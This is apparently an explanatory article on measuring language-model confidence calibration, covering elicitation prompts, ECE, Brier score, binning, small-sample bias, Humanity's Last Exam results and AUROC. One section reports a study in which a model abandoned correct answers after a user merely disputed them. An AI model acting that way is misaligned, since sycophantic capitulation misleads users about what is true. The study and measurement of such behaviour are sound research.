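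Most of the improvement came from the instruction to give a short guess. Adding the request for a probability changed the AUROC of token confidence by −0.002 in one sequence of edits and −0.033 in another. With a separate elicitation call, token confidence is most naturally computed in the first conversation, where the model wrote the answer without any mention of confidence. For the answers that Kim and Kang collected this way, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.775 in its own prompt, compared with 0.708 for stated confidence.

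### Follow-ups that sound like doubt

Asking a model "How sure are you?" later in the same conversation can unintentionally suggest that its answer is wrong. People often ask this when they suspect a mistake, and a model trained on conversations may react as if the user does. Tran (2026) measured how models react to different follow-ups in *Not One Belief*. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received one further message from the user.

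| Follow-up | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | New accuracy | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 | 30.0% | −0.16 |
| Answer again, but keep the answer unless sure it was wrong | 5 | 0 | 57.0% | −0.10 |
| "Yes, that's correct", then a request to answer again | 8 | 2 | 56.5% | −0.10 |
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 | 55.5% | −0.01 |

A challenge that offered no evidence and no alternative halved the model's accuracy. Confidence fell most after the challenge, but it also fell by ten points after the user agreed, which is hard to explain as a reaction to doubt. The other models mostly did not show this drop. Phi-4's stated confidence moved in the opposite direction after each of Tran's four main follow-ups, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose by about four points when the user agreed.

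Tran asked models for a new answer, not only for a confidence as in a separate elicitation call, so the effects may differ in size there. The variation between models could still mislead anyone comparing checkpoints. If one checkpoint lowers its confidence by ten points whenever the user writes again and another doesn't, continuing the conversation creates a difference unrelated to how well either judges its answers.

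The same experiment shows why evaluators must still grade the first answer, since ECE and AUROC can improve while the answers get worse. In another condition, the user disputed the answer and suggested a plausible wrong one. On the 195 questions with usable confidences, accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. When Tran scored each stated confidence against the answer given in the same turn, ECE improved from 0.497 to 0.375 and AUROC from 0.564 to 0.729.

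Neutral wording and a fresh conversation lower the risk. "How likely is this answer to be correct?" suggests less doubt than "Are you sure?", and a fresh conversation has no earlier exchange that the question could seem to challenge. The evaluator should also read a sample of the raw replies, since a model that writes "Actually, the answer is Madison. Probability: 90" has rated its new answer instead of the original one.

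### Answers presented as the model's own

Putting the answer in the assistant's own message has the opposite effect and raises the stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an average rise of 18 points for open models on multiple-choice questions. On the same kind of questions, GPT-5.2's stated confidence rose by 11 points. The open models also gave higher numbers when the questions had no answer options, by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, 8 on TruthfulQA and 16 on a version of MMLU with the options removed.

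The multiple-choice results show that the extra confidence can't all be justified. Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence, the totals averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's message.

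Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model trusts an answer in its own message because it would normally have written something else if it had doubts. They also point out that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, should have had the opposite effect, favoring answers in the user's message. But one of their prompts asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the answer's position. Running the same prompts with only that word changed would separate the two causes.

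An inline report always follows an answer in the model's own message, so the answer's position alone should make many reports from fresh conversations lower than inline ones. These lower reports could improve or worsen calibration even if the second call detected no additional errors.

The effect on ranking is less certain, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores rather than AUROC. But the shift they observed was uneven, and was most visible in a group of wrong answers that received almost no confidence when placed in the user's message and as much as 60% when placed in the assistant's. If the same happens with answers that models actually give, moving the answer to the user's message could also improve discrimination.

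An evaluator can test whether a separate call changes the numbers for a particular model by collecting inline reports, then asking about the same answers in fresh conversations. Existing experiments give little reason to expect a consistent gain from separate calls. The reason to use them is that they don't affect the reasoning or the answer, which matters most when comparing checkpoints. An inline request may work just as well for someone who only wants to rank a single deployed model's answers.

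## How are reliability diagrams and expected calibration error computed?

Suppose checkpoint A answers 100 questions and states one of four confidence values for each answer. The table groups the answers by stated confidence. The gap is the stated confidence minus the accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65–0.90 |
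| 0.80 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.42–0.75 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30–0.70 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06–0.51 |

The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of the group that is correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is its average stated confidence. For checkpoint A,

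$$0.40 \times 0.15 + 0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.15.$$

Overall, checkpoint A gets 62% of the questions right and states 77% confidence on average. This 15-point difference equals its ECE because the checkpoint is overconfident in every group. ECE can be larger than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, but never smaller. For example, if a model were ten points overconfident on half its answers and ten points underconfident on the other half, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, but its ECE would be 0.10.

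ECE became the usual measure after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied it to image classifiers. A network's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen label. A 110-layer network was much more confident than accurate, while a small network of an older design was not. ECE can be computed the same way from confidence numbers that a language model writes out.

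Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, for uses where the worst case matters most. It is 0.20 for checkpoint A. This score is very sensitive to small groups. If a model states 90% only once and that answer is wrong, its maximum calibration error is at least 0.90, even if its other answers are well calibrated.

### Drawing the diagram

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against stated confidence, with one point per group. Checkpoint A's points are at (0.30, 0.20), (0.60, 0.50), (0.80, 0.60) and (0.95, 0.80). A diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks perfect calibration. All four points lie below it, so the checkpoint is overconfident in every group. Each point's vertical distance from the line is the gap in the table.

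Each point also needs an uncertainty bar, because 18 correct answers out of 30 could easily have been 16 or 20. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which works better for small groups than the usual two standard errors on either side. The bars at 0.95 and 0.80 end below the diagonal, so the overconfidence there is unlikely to be due to chance. The bars at 0.60 and 0.30 cross it, so we can't tell from these 30 answers whether the checkpoint is overconfident at lower values.

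As Guo and colleagues point out, a plain reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a reader may give the ten answers at 0.30 as much weight as the forty at 0.95. Printing the count beside each point, or drawing a histogram of the confidences underneath, solves this.

Some plotting programs set the horizontal position of each point or bar at the middle of its confidence range instead of at the group's average confidence. If a model states 100% confidence for every answer in the 90% to 100% range, the program draws the point at 95% and understates the model's overconfidence by five percentage points.

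### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score needs no groups. It squares the difference between each stated confidence $C_i$ and correctness label $Y_i$ and takes the average:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i - Y_i)^2.$$

A correct answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. Checkpoint A's sum is 22.6, so its Brier score is 0.226. The eight wrong answers at 0.95 account for almost a third of that.

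If the answers are grouped by stated value, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \text{acc})^2 \;+\; \text{acc}(1-\text{acc}),$$

where $\text{acc}$ is the overall accuracy. For checkpoint A this is

$$0.226 = 0.024 - 0.0336 + 0.2356.$$

- **Calibration error** (0.024) is built from the same gaps as ECE, but squares them. Relabelling the confidences would remove it. If checkpoint A's four values became 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20, its Brier score on these answers would fall to 0.202.
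- **Resolution** (0.0336) measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and it lowers the score. More than half of checkpoint A's resolution comes from the ten answers at 0.30, whose accuracy is 42 points below average. The thirty answers at 0.80 contribute almost nothing, because their accuracy of 60% is close to the overall 62%.
- **Outcome uncertainty** (0.2356) depends only on the overall accuracy. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are correct, and falls to 0 when all are correct or all are wrong.

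If checkpoint A had stated 62% for every answer, its ECE would have been 0 and its Brier score 0.2356. This constant confidence has a better ECE than the checkpoint's actual confidences but a slightly worse Brier score. The actual confidences are too high, but they contain some information about which answers are wrong.

The Brier score also rewards a model for stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$ and the model states $c$, its expected score is

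$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $c = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 90% gives 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE lacks this property, as the constant 62% shows.

The square root of the calibration part is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which some benchmarks report instead of ECE. For checkpoint A it is 0.155, close to the ECE of 0.15 because the four gaps are similar. The two differ more when a few answers have large gaps. If 10% of a model's answers have gaps of 50 points and the rest are perfectly calibrated, ECE is 0.05 and RMS error is 0.16. RMS error is never lower than ECE for the same groups, so the two aren't directly comparable.

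### Which answers share a group

Checkpoint A uses only four confidence values, so each value forms its own group. When a model uses more, the evaluator has to decide which values to combine. The evaluator usually divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. Fifteen bins are common (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*).

Putting different confidence values in the same bin can hide errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 0.81, all correct, and 50 at 0.89, of which 35 are correct. With a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured ECE is 0. Grouping by stated value shows that the model is 19 points underconfident at 0.81 and 19 points overconfident at 0.89, for an ECE of 0.19. Merging groups can lower ECE but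 can't raise it.

The split of the Brier score into three parts also stops being exact. This model's Brier score is 0.141, but with one bin the parts add up to 0.1275 because the formula leaves out the differences within the bin.

Bin edges also cause problems for stated confidence, because models often give round numbers and many edges are round numbers. Guo and colleagues' bins include their upper edge but not their lower one, so with ten bins a confidence of 0.80 shares a bin with 0.75, while a program with the opposite rule puts it with 0.85. Their lowest bin also excludes 0. That hardly matters for an image classifier, whose highest probability is never 0, but a language model can write "0%", and a program that follows the formula literally would drop the answer. Small rounding errors in how a computer stores decimals can also push a value across an edge, and storing confidences as whole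 percentages avoids this.

Equal-count bins contain the same number of answers each, so none is very small. They work well when most confidences differ, but stated confidences are often tied. Suppose an evaluator sorts checkpoint A's answers by confidence and cuts them into bins of 20. The forty answers at 0.95 fill two bins, and their order in the file determines which bin each answer goes into. If the correct answers come first, one bin has 20 correct out of 20 and the other has 12. These two bins then contribute 0.08 to the ECE, whereas the same forty answers in a single bin would contribute 0.06.

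Grouping by distinct value usually suits stated confidence best because it avoids cancellation within bins, problems at bin edges and ties split across bins. However, it is unreliable for rare values. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% only once, the gap is 0.20 if that answer is right and 0.80 if it is wrong, so the expected gap is 0.32. An evaluator can merge values that have fewer than, say, 20 answers with the nearest value, but should choose this rule before looking at the results.

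Smoothing replaces the bins with weighted averages. At each stated confidence $c$, a simple version averages the differences between confidence and label over all the answers, giving more weight to those with nearby confidences:

$$g(c) = \frac{\sum_i K_h(c - C_i)\,(C_i - Y_i)}{\sum_i K_h(c - C_i)}.$$

The weight $K_h$ is typically a bell curve of width $h$, and the smoothed error is the average absolute value of $g$ over the answers. There are no group edges, so a tiny change in confidence can't move an answer into another group. But the evaluator has to choose the width. For the answers at 0.81 and 0.89, the smoothed error is 0.19 with a width of 0.01, 0.11 with a width of 0.05, and 0.01 with a width of 0.2.

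Another measure, the distance from calibration, is how far the stated confidences would have to move to become calibrated. Sun and colleagues credit this definition to Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran (2023). In the example, the model would be perfectly calibrated if every confidence moved by 0.04, to 0.85. The distance is therefore at most 0.04, although the ECE by stated value is 0.19.

The better measure depends on how people use the numbers. Someone who treats 81% and 89% as roughly the same confidence will find that about 85% of those answers are right, so the small distance suits them. The 0.19 is more useful for a system that accepts answers above 85% without checking and sends the rest to a person. That system will accept the 89% answers, which are right 70% of the time, and have someone check the 81% answers, which are always right. The choice of estimator mattered little in Kim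 and Kang's data, but it can matter a lot when a model's values fall on both sides of a bin edge or its errors go in both directions.

### Errors that come from small samples

Using many small groups avoids cancellation but makes a model look worse calibrated than it is. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at 80% and gives 25 answers with that confidence. On average 20 will be correct, but any particular set may have 18 or 22. ECE counts both as an error of 0.08, because it ignores the direction of the gap. With true accuracy $p$ and $n$ answers, the expected gap is roughly

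$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which gives about 0.06 here. It falls to 0.03 with 100 answers and 0.016 with 400. The bias doesn't average out across groups, since a perfectly calibrated model with twenty such groups of 25 still has an expected ECE of about 0.06.

A simulation can estimate how large the bias is for a particular set of confidences. It keeps every stated confidence but replaces each correctness label with a random one, which is 1 with a probability equal to the confidence. It then computes the ECE, and repeats this about a thousand times. For checkpoint A's confidences, the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is about 0.056. The observed 0.15 is far higher, but an ECE of 0.07 on the same confidences would have been little evidence of miscalibration.

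The bias is easier to remove from squared gaps. For a group with a single stated value, the expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus the random variance of the accuracy, $p(1-p)/n$. A debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of that variance:

$$(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b - 1}.$$

This gives 0.0184, 0.0317, −0.0032 and −0.0078 for checkpoint A's four groups, ordered from 0.95 down to 0.30. The last two are negative because their gaps are smaller than chance alone typically produces in groups of that size. The weighted average falls from 0.024 to 0.0155, and its square root falls from 0.155 to 0.124. A fifth of checkpoint A's apparent RMS error therefore comes from the small sample.

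Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) introduced a debiased estimator for models with a finite number of possible outputs, according to Sun and colleagues. It suits a language model that gives its confidence in whole percentages. The Brier score doesn't need this correction because it is a simple average over answers, but sampling noise inflates both its calibration and resolution parts.

### How uncertain is the estimate?

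Removing the bias still leaves random error, so a calibration score needs a confidence interval. A common way to get one is the bootstrap. It draws many data sets of the same size from the observed answers, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies. Sun and colleagues found that this works badly for calibration error, especially when the true error is small. In simulations with 100 data points, 90% bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less than 90% of the time. Each resampled set keeps the accidental gaps between confidence and accuracy in the original data and adds new ones, so the bootstrap can count noise as real miscalibration.

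Sun and colleagues instead derive an interval for the squared calibration error from the debiased estimator. As the number of answers $n$ grows, the random error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the model is miscalibrated, and faster if it is perfectly calibrated. Their method therefore treats estimates close to zero separately and includes zero in the interval when the data are compatible with perfect calibration. Taking square roots of the endpoints gives an interval for the RMS error.

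The bootstrap can lead to a different conclusion than Sun and colleagues' method for computing confidence intervals. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. Their interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, which is consistent with perfect calibration.

They also tried their method on stated confidence, using the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU. With 20 bins, the ordinary ECE was 0.373 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.139 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.090 for Qwen3-8B and 0.072 for Qwen3-14B. Only the Llama-2 model showed statistically significant miscalibration. An ECE of 0.09 on 100 questions is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. The other three models may still be miscalibrated, because a test with so few questions can easily miss an error of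 several points.

The guarantee behind the interval is also poorly suited to stated confidence, because it requires confidences to spread over the whole available range, so that each bin's share of the answers shrinks as the bins get narrower. If a model writes 95 for half its answers, the bin containing 95 will hold at least half of them however narrow it is. Simulating data with the model's actual confidence values would show whether the interval still works.

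It is often enough to calculate the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which needs no bins. Its standard error is the standard deviation of $C_i - Y_i$ divided by $\sqrt{N}$. For checkpoint A the difference is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.045, so a 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.24. Since the true ECE can't be smaller than the true difference, 0.06 is also a cautious lower limit for ECE. This method can't detect miscalibration when overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in another, so it only supplements the diagram.

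### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent benchmark that reports calibration error alongside accuracy. It has 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest have short answers. The system prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, in that order, so HLE uses inline reports. A second model, o3-mini, extracts the answer and the confidence and checks whether the answer matches the reference. HLE reports calibration as RMS calibration error in percentage points.

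These were the results at launch in early 2025, from the highest calibration error to the lowest:

| Model | Calibration error | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 | 4.6 |
| Grok 2 | 87 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 83 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 82 | 6.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort (text only) | 80 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 73 | 8.5 |

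When accuracy is close to zero, calibration error mostly measures how high the stated confidences are. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 100 minus its accuracy, which is 97 at GPT-4o's accuracy. GPT-4o's calibration error was 89, so it was nearly that overconfident.

Some of this overconfidence comes from how Phan and colleagues chose the questions. They tested each candidate question on several leading models and kept short-answer questions only if every model failed. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a large pool of questions, and an evaluator keeps only those it got wrong. The model will be overconfident on those questions, because its accuracy will be about zero but it will still state 80% confidence on some of them, since one in five of its answers at 80% was wrong. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were all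 used for this filtering and appear in the table. But selection can't fully explain the overconfidence, because Grok 2 wasn't used for filtering and had a calibration error of 87.

The calibration error also rises because o3-mini is instructed to record a confidence of 100% when a response doesn't contain one. For example, a model might state 60% confidence for nine tenths of its answers and give no number for the rest, and be right 10% of the time in both groups. Its RMS error would be 50 percentage points on the answers with a stated confidence, but about 55 on all answers with the missing confidences recorded as 100%. Phan and colleagues don't report how often responses lacked a confidence.

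Errors in the reference answers also make models look overconfident, because a correct answer given with high confidence is marked wrong. In an audit of 200 questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the reference answer in 15.4% of cases, and in about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. But if 15% of the references were wrong, a model that was right 95% of the time and reported 95% confidence would be scored as right about 81% of the time, and so would look 14 points overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a corrected set of questions and measures how the flaws bias accuracy and calibration.

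Phan and colleagues read high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, meaning that a model presents false statements as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that either can occur without the other. If a model always reports 0% confidence, its calibration error is 0 when all its answers are wrong and 100 when they are all correct, even though it never hallucinates in the second case. These cases are extreme, but the objection is sound because calibration error doesn't measure how often a model gives false answers.

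Accuracy on the benchmark has risen a great deal since launch. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these figures for February 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50; Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46; GPT-5 Pro had 31.6% and 49; and Kimi K2.5 had 24.4% and 67. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, updated in September 2026, the most accurate model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39.

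Higher accuracy lowers calibration error even if a model keeps stating the same confidences. At 54.8% accuracy, a model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 45, not far above the leading model's 39. Most of the fall from 89 to 39 could have happened without any improvement in how models judge their own answers.

Comparing models of similar accuracy is more informative. The next two on the leaderboard are right 46.5% and 46.4% of the time, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Because RMS error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, the first model's average confidence is at most about 67%. The second model's error is only three points below what it would get by always stating 100% confidence. Further down, a model with 20.3% accuracy has a calibration error of 34, while one with 21.6% has 72. Accuracy therefore doesn't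 explain some large differences in calibration between current models.

Scale Labs gives a margin of error of about two points for the leading accuracies but none for the calibration errors. It also reports no scores on the private questions that the organizers hold back to check whether models have learned the public ones. Those scores would be useful for calibration too, because a language model that has memorized some of the public answers could look better calibrated than it is. When Sun and colleagues tested an image classifier on its own training images, its estimated calibration error was close to zero, because it had learned the right labels and was almost certain of them.

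## What does AUROC measure?

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidences, not on their size. To compute it, pair every correct answer with every wrong answer. A pair scores 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence, 0 if the wrong answer does, and ½ if the two are tied. AUROC is the average score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{C_+ > C_-\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{C_+ = C_-\}}{n_+\, n_-}.$$

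Here $C_+$ is the confidence of a correct answer, $C_-$ is the confidence of a wrong answer, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. Checkpoint A from the previous section has 62 correct and 38 wrong answers, which make 62 × 38 = 2,356 pairs. Each row of the table below counts the pairs whose correct answer has the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Correct | Wrong | Pairs ranked correctly | Tied pairs |
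|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32 | 8 | 32 × 30 = 960 | 32 × 8 = 256 |
| 0.80 | 18 | 12 | 18 × 18 = 324 | 18 × 12 = 216 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 10 | 10 × 8 = 80 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 × 8 = 16 |

The 32 correct answers at 0.95, for example, outrank the 30 wrong answers at lower values. In total, the checkpoint ranks 1,364 pairs correctly and ties 588, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1{,}364 + 294}{2{,}356} = 0.704.$$

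### The area under the curve

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and measuring that area is a second way to compute it. Suppose a system accepts every answer whose confidence is at or above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls.

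Checkpoint A's curve starts at (0, 0) because the system accepts no answers when the threshold is above 0.95. At a threshold of 0.95, it accepts 8 of the 38 wrong answers and 32 of the 62 correct ones, which gives the point (0.21, 0.52). The next points, joined by straight lines, are (0.53, 0.81) at a threshold of 0.80 and (0.79, 0.97) at 0.60. At 0.30 the system accepts every answer, so the curve ends at (1, 1). If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would follow the diagonal and the area under it would be 0.5.

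Dividing the area under the curve into vertical strips, one for each confidence value, shows why it equals the average score over pairs. The strip for 0.80 is 12/38 wide, because 12 of the 38 wrong answers have that confidence. Its lower part is a rectangle of height 32/62, because 32 of the 62 correct answers have higher confidence. The rectangle's area is 12 × 32 out of 2,356, which is the share of pairs in which a wrong answer at 0.80 ranks below a correct one. Above it is a triangle of height 18/62, for the 18 correct answers that are also at 0.80. The triangle has half the area of the rectangle around it, so each tied pair counts as half. The four strips have areas of 128, 492, 550 and 488 out of 2,356, which add up to the same 1,658 as before.

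### Why recalibration doesn't improve the ranking

Applying a strictly increasing function (one that gives a larger output whenever its input is larger) to all the confidences doesn't change AUROC, because every pair stays in the same order and every tie stays tied. For example, relabelling checkpoint A's values to match its accuracy, as in the previous section, cuts its ECE on these answers to 0 but leaves its AUROC at 0.704.

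Temperature scaling is a common function of this kind. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant $T$, and it is separate from the temperature at which a model samples text. With $T = 2$, it replaces the odds by their square root. Checkpoint A's confidences become 0.81, 0.67, 0.55 and 0.40, and its ECE falls to 0.055. Platt scaling adds a shift:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a z + b)}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

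This also keeps the order as long as $a$ is positive. The guarantee applies when each answer has a single confidence. In an image classifier, temperature scaling acts on the scores of all the labels at once, so it can change which of two images has the higher top probability.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of confidence values, but it can create ties. If accuracy falls as confidence rises between two neighboring values, the fitted curve gives both the same output. Suppose an evaluator fits the curve on a small sample in which checkpoint A happens to be more accurate at 0.60 than at 0.80. The curve would merge the two values, and AUROC on the 100 answers above would fall from 0.704 to 0.691.

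All of this assumes that the same function is applied to every answer. Fitting a separate curve for each subject can change how answers from different subjects rank against each other, which can raise or lower the overall AUROC. Otherwise, improving the ranking requires new information about the answers or a change to the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training that brought every tested model to an AUROC of about 0.75, including one that started at 0.601.

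### Ties and coarse scales

A quarter of checkpoint A's pairs are tied. Its AUROC would be 0.829 if finer confidence values broke all those ties correctly, and 0.579 if they broke them all incorrectly. Counting each tie as half gives the expected AUROC if ties were broken at random. A program that sorts the answers by confidence without accounting for ties can return anything in this range, depending on the order of the answers in the file.

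A coarser scale creates more ties. If checkpoint A were limited to "high" for 0.95 and 0.80 and "low" for 0.60 and 0.30, its AUROC would drop to 0.640, although its underlying confidence in each answer would be the same. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to state percentages and then tested them with "high", "medium" and "low". For the words, they reported only AUROC, because the words have an order but no agreed probabilities. AUROC was slightly lower than with percentages, which they attributed to the coarse scale.

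Heavy use of one value also limits how high AUROC can go, which gives a way to check published figures. In Dai and Wang's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for about 65% of its wrong answers and 69% of its correct ones, so its ROC curve must begin with a straight line from (0, 0) to about (0.65, 0.69). Even if the model ranked all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC would be only 0.57, but the paper reports 0.79. These figures are averages over three question sets, so they needn't fit together exactly, but the gap is so large that either the model behaved very differently on the three sets or one of the figures is wrong.

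### When few answers are wrong

The number of pairs makes AUROC look more precise than it is. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 questions right, there are 9,900 pairs but only ten wrong answers, and each wrong answer is in a tenth of the pairs. Moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.1.

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 approximation gives the standard error of an AUROC estimate. For a true AUROC of 0.80 and 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.014 with 500 wrong answers, 0.019 with 100 and 0.052 with ten. Checkpoint A's standard error is also about 0.05, so a 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.60 to 0.81.

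AUROC can't be calculated for a model that answers every question correctly, because it compares the model's confidence across pairs of one right and one wrong answer. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested five GPT models on 108 medical questions with fixed options. Four had AUROCs between 0.644 and 0.919. The paper reports none for GPT-5.5, citing a ceiling effect. Evaluators therefore need harder questions for strong models, even if they care only about confidence.

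Published error margins for AUROC may cover only part of the uncertainty. Del and colleagues report the AUROC of a single response as 66.4 ± 7.6 on the 60 AIME problems and 78.7 ± 1.0 on 1,351 other mathematics questions, where 100 is perfect. They calculated these margins by resampling the models' responses to the same questions, so a different set of 60 problems could shift the result further.

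### Mixing easy and hard questions

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, gets 90 right and always states 90% confidence. It then answers 100 hard questions, gets 30 right and always states 30%. Within each set the confidence is constant, so AUROC is 0.5. If we pool the sets, there are 120 correct and 80 wrong answers, which make 9,600 pairs:

- 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs have a correct easy answer and a wrong hard one, and the model ranks them correctly.
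- 30 × 10 = 300 pairs have a correct hard answer and a wrong easy one, and the model ranks them incorrectly.
- The other 3,000 pairs come from within one set and are tied.

The pooled AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600 = 0.81, although the model's confidence only distinguishes hard questions from easy ones and doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either set.

Pooling can also hide a good ranking. Suppose the model states 0.7 confidence for correct answers and 0.6 for wrong ones on the easy set, and 0.9 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones on the hard set. The ranking within each set is perfect, but the pooled AUROC is 0.34 because the 70 wrong hard answers rank above the 90 correct easy ones.

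A high AUROC alone doesn't show that a model can judge its own answers, because its confidence may only reflect how hard each question is. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions whose difficulty was spread evenly from always answered correctly to never answered correctly. They set the confidence for each question to the chance of answering it correctly, ignoring the answer actually given. This confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 and almost perfect calibration. They call such confidence uninformative in practice, which seems too harsh because it would help a user decide which answers to check.

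Mixed difficulty also affects people's scores. Psychologists often adjust a task's difficulty throughout an experiment to keep a person's accuracy steady. Rahnev and Fleming (2019) found in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* that this inflated AUROC and four other measures, compared with one fixed difficulty.

Del and colleagues compute AUROC separately for each task and then average, so differences between tasks don't affect the score. A stricter method samples several answers to each question and compares only answers to the same question. Confidence based only on a question's difficulty then scores 0.5. This method takes more compute and uses only the questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Pooled AUROC is still the right measure for a system that will receive the same mix of questions and must choose which answers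 to check.

### Choosing which answers to keep

In selective answering, a system keeps the answers above a threshold and withholds the rest or sends them to a person. Coverage is the share of answers it keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. For checkpoint A:

| Threshold | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 20.0% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 28.6% |
| 0.60 | 90% | 33.3% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 38.0% |

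A risk-coverage curve plots these error rates against coverage. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses one, so the curve is more useful for choosing that threshold. If an application can tolerate only 10% errors, no threshold will make checkpoint A good enough. Recalibration doesn't change the curve, but it makes the threshold easier to set, because answers with a confidence of 0.90 will then be right about 90% of the time.

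The area under the curve summarizes it, and lower is better. If the system takes tied answers in random order, checkpoint A's area is 0.253. A perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.084, and a constant confidence would give 0.38, the overall error rate. The area reflects overall accuracy as well as ranking, as does Tian and colleagues' AUC, which uses accuracy in place of risk. A model that is wrong 10% of the time and always states the same confidence has an area of 0.10, which is better than checkpoint A's, even though a constant confidence doesn't help choose among answers.

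Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured how much four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gain from this kind of selection on 5,000 TriviaQA questions. He used token confidence rather than stated confidence. These are his results for three of them when the system keeps the most confident half of the answers:

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, top half | Gain (points) |
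|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.847 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.833 | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.760 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 |

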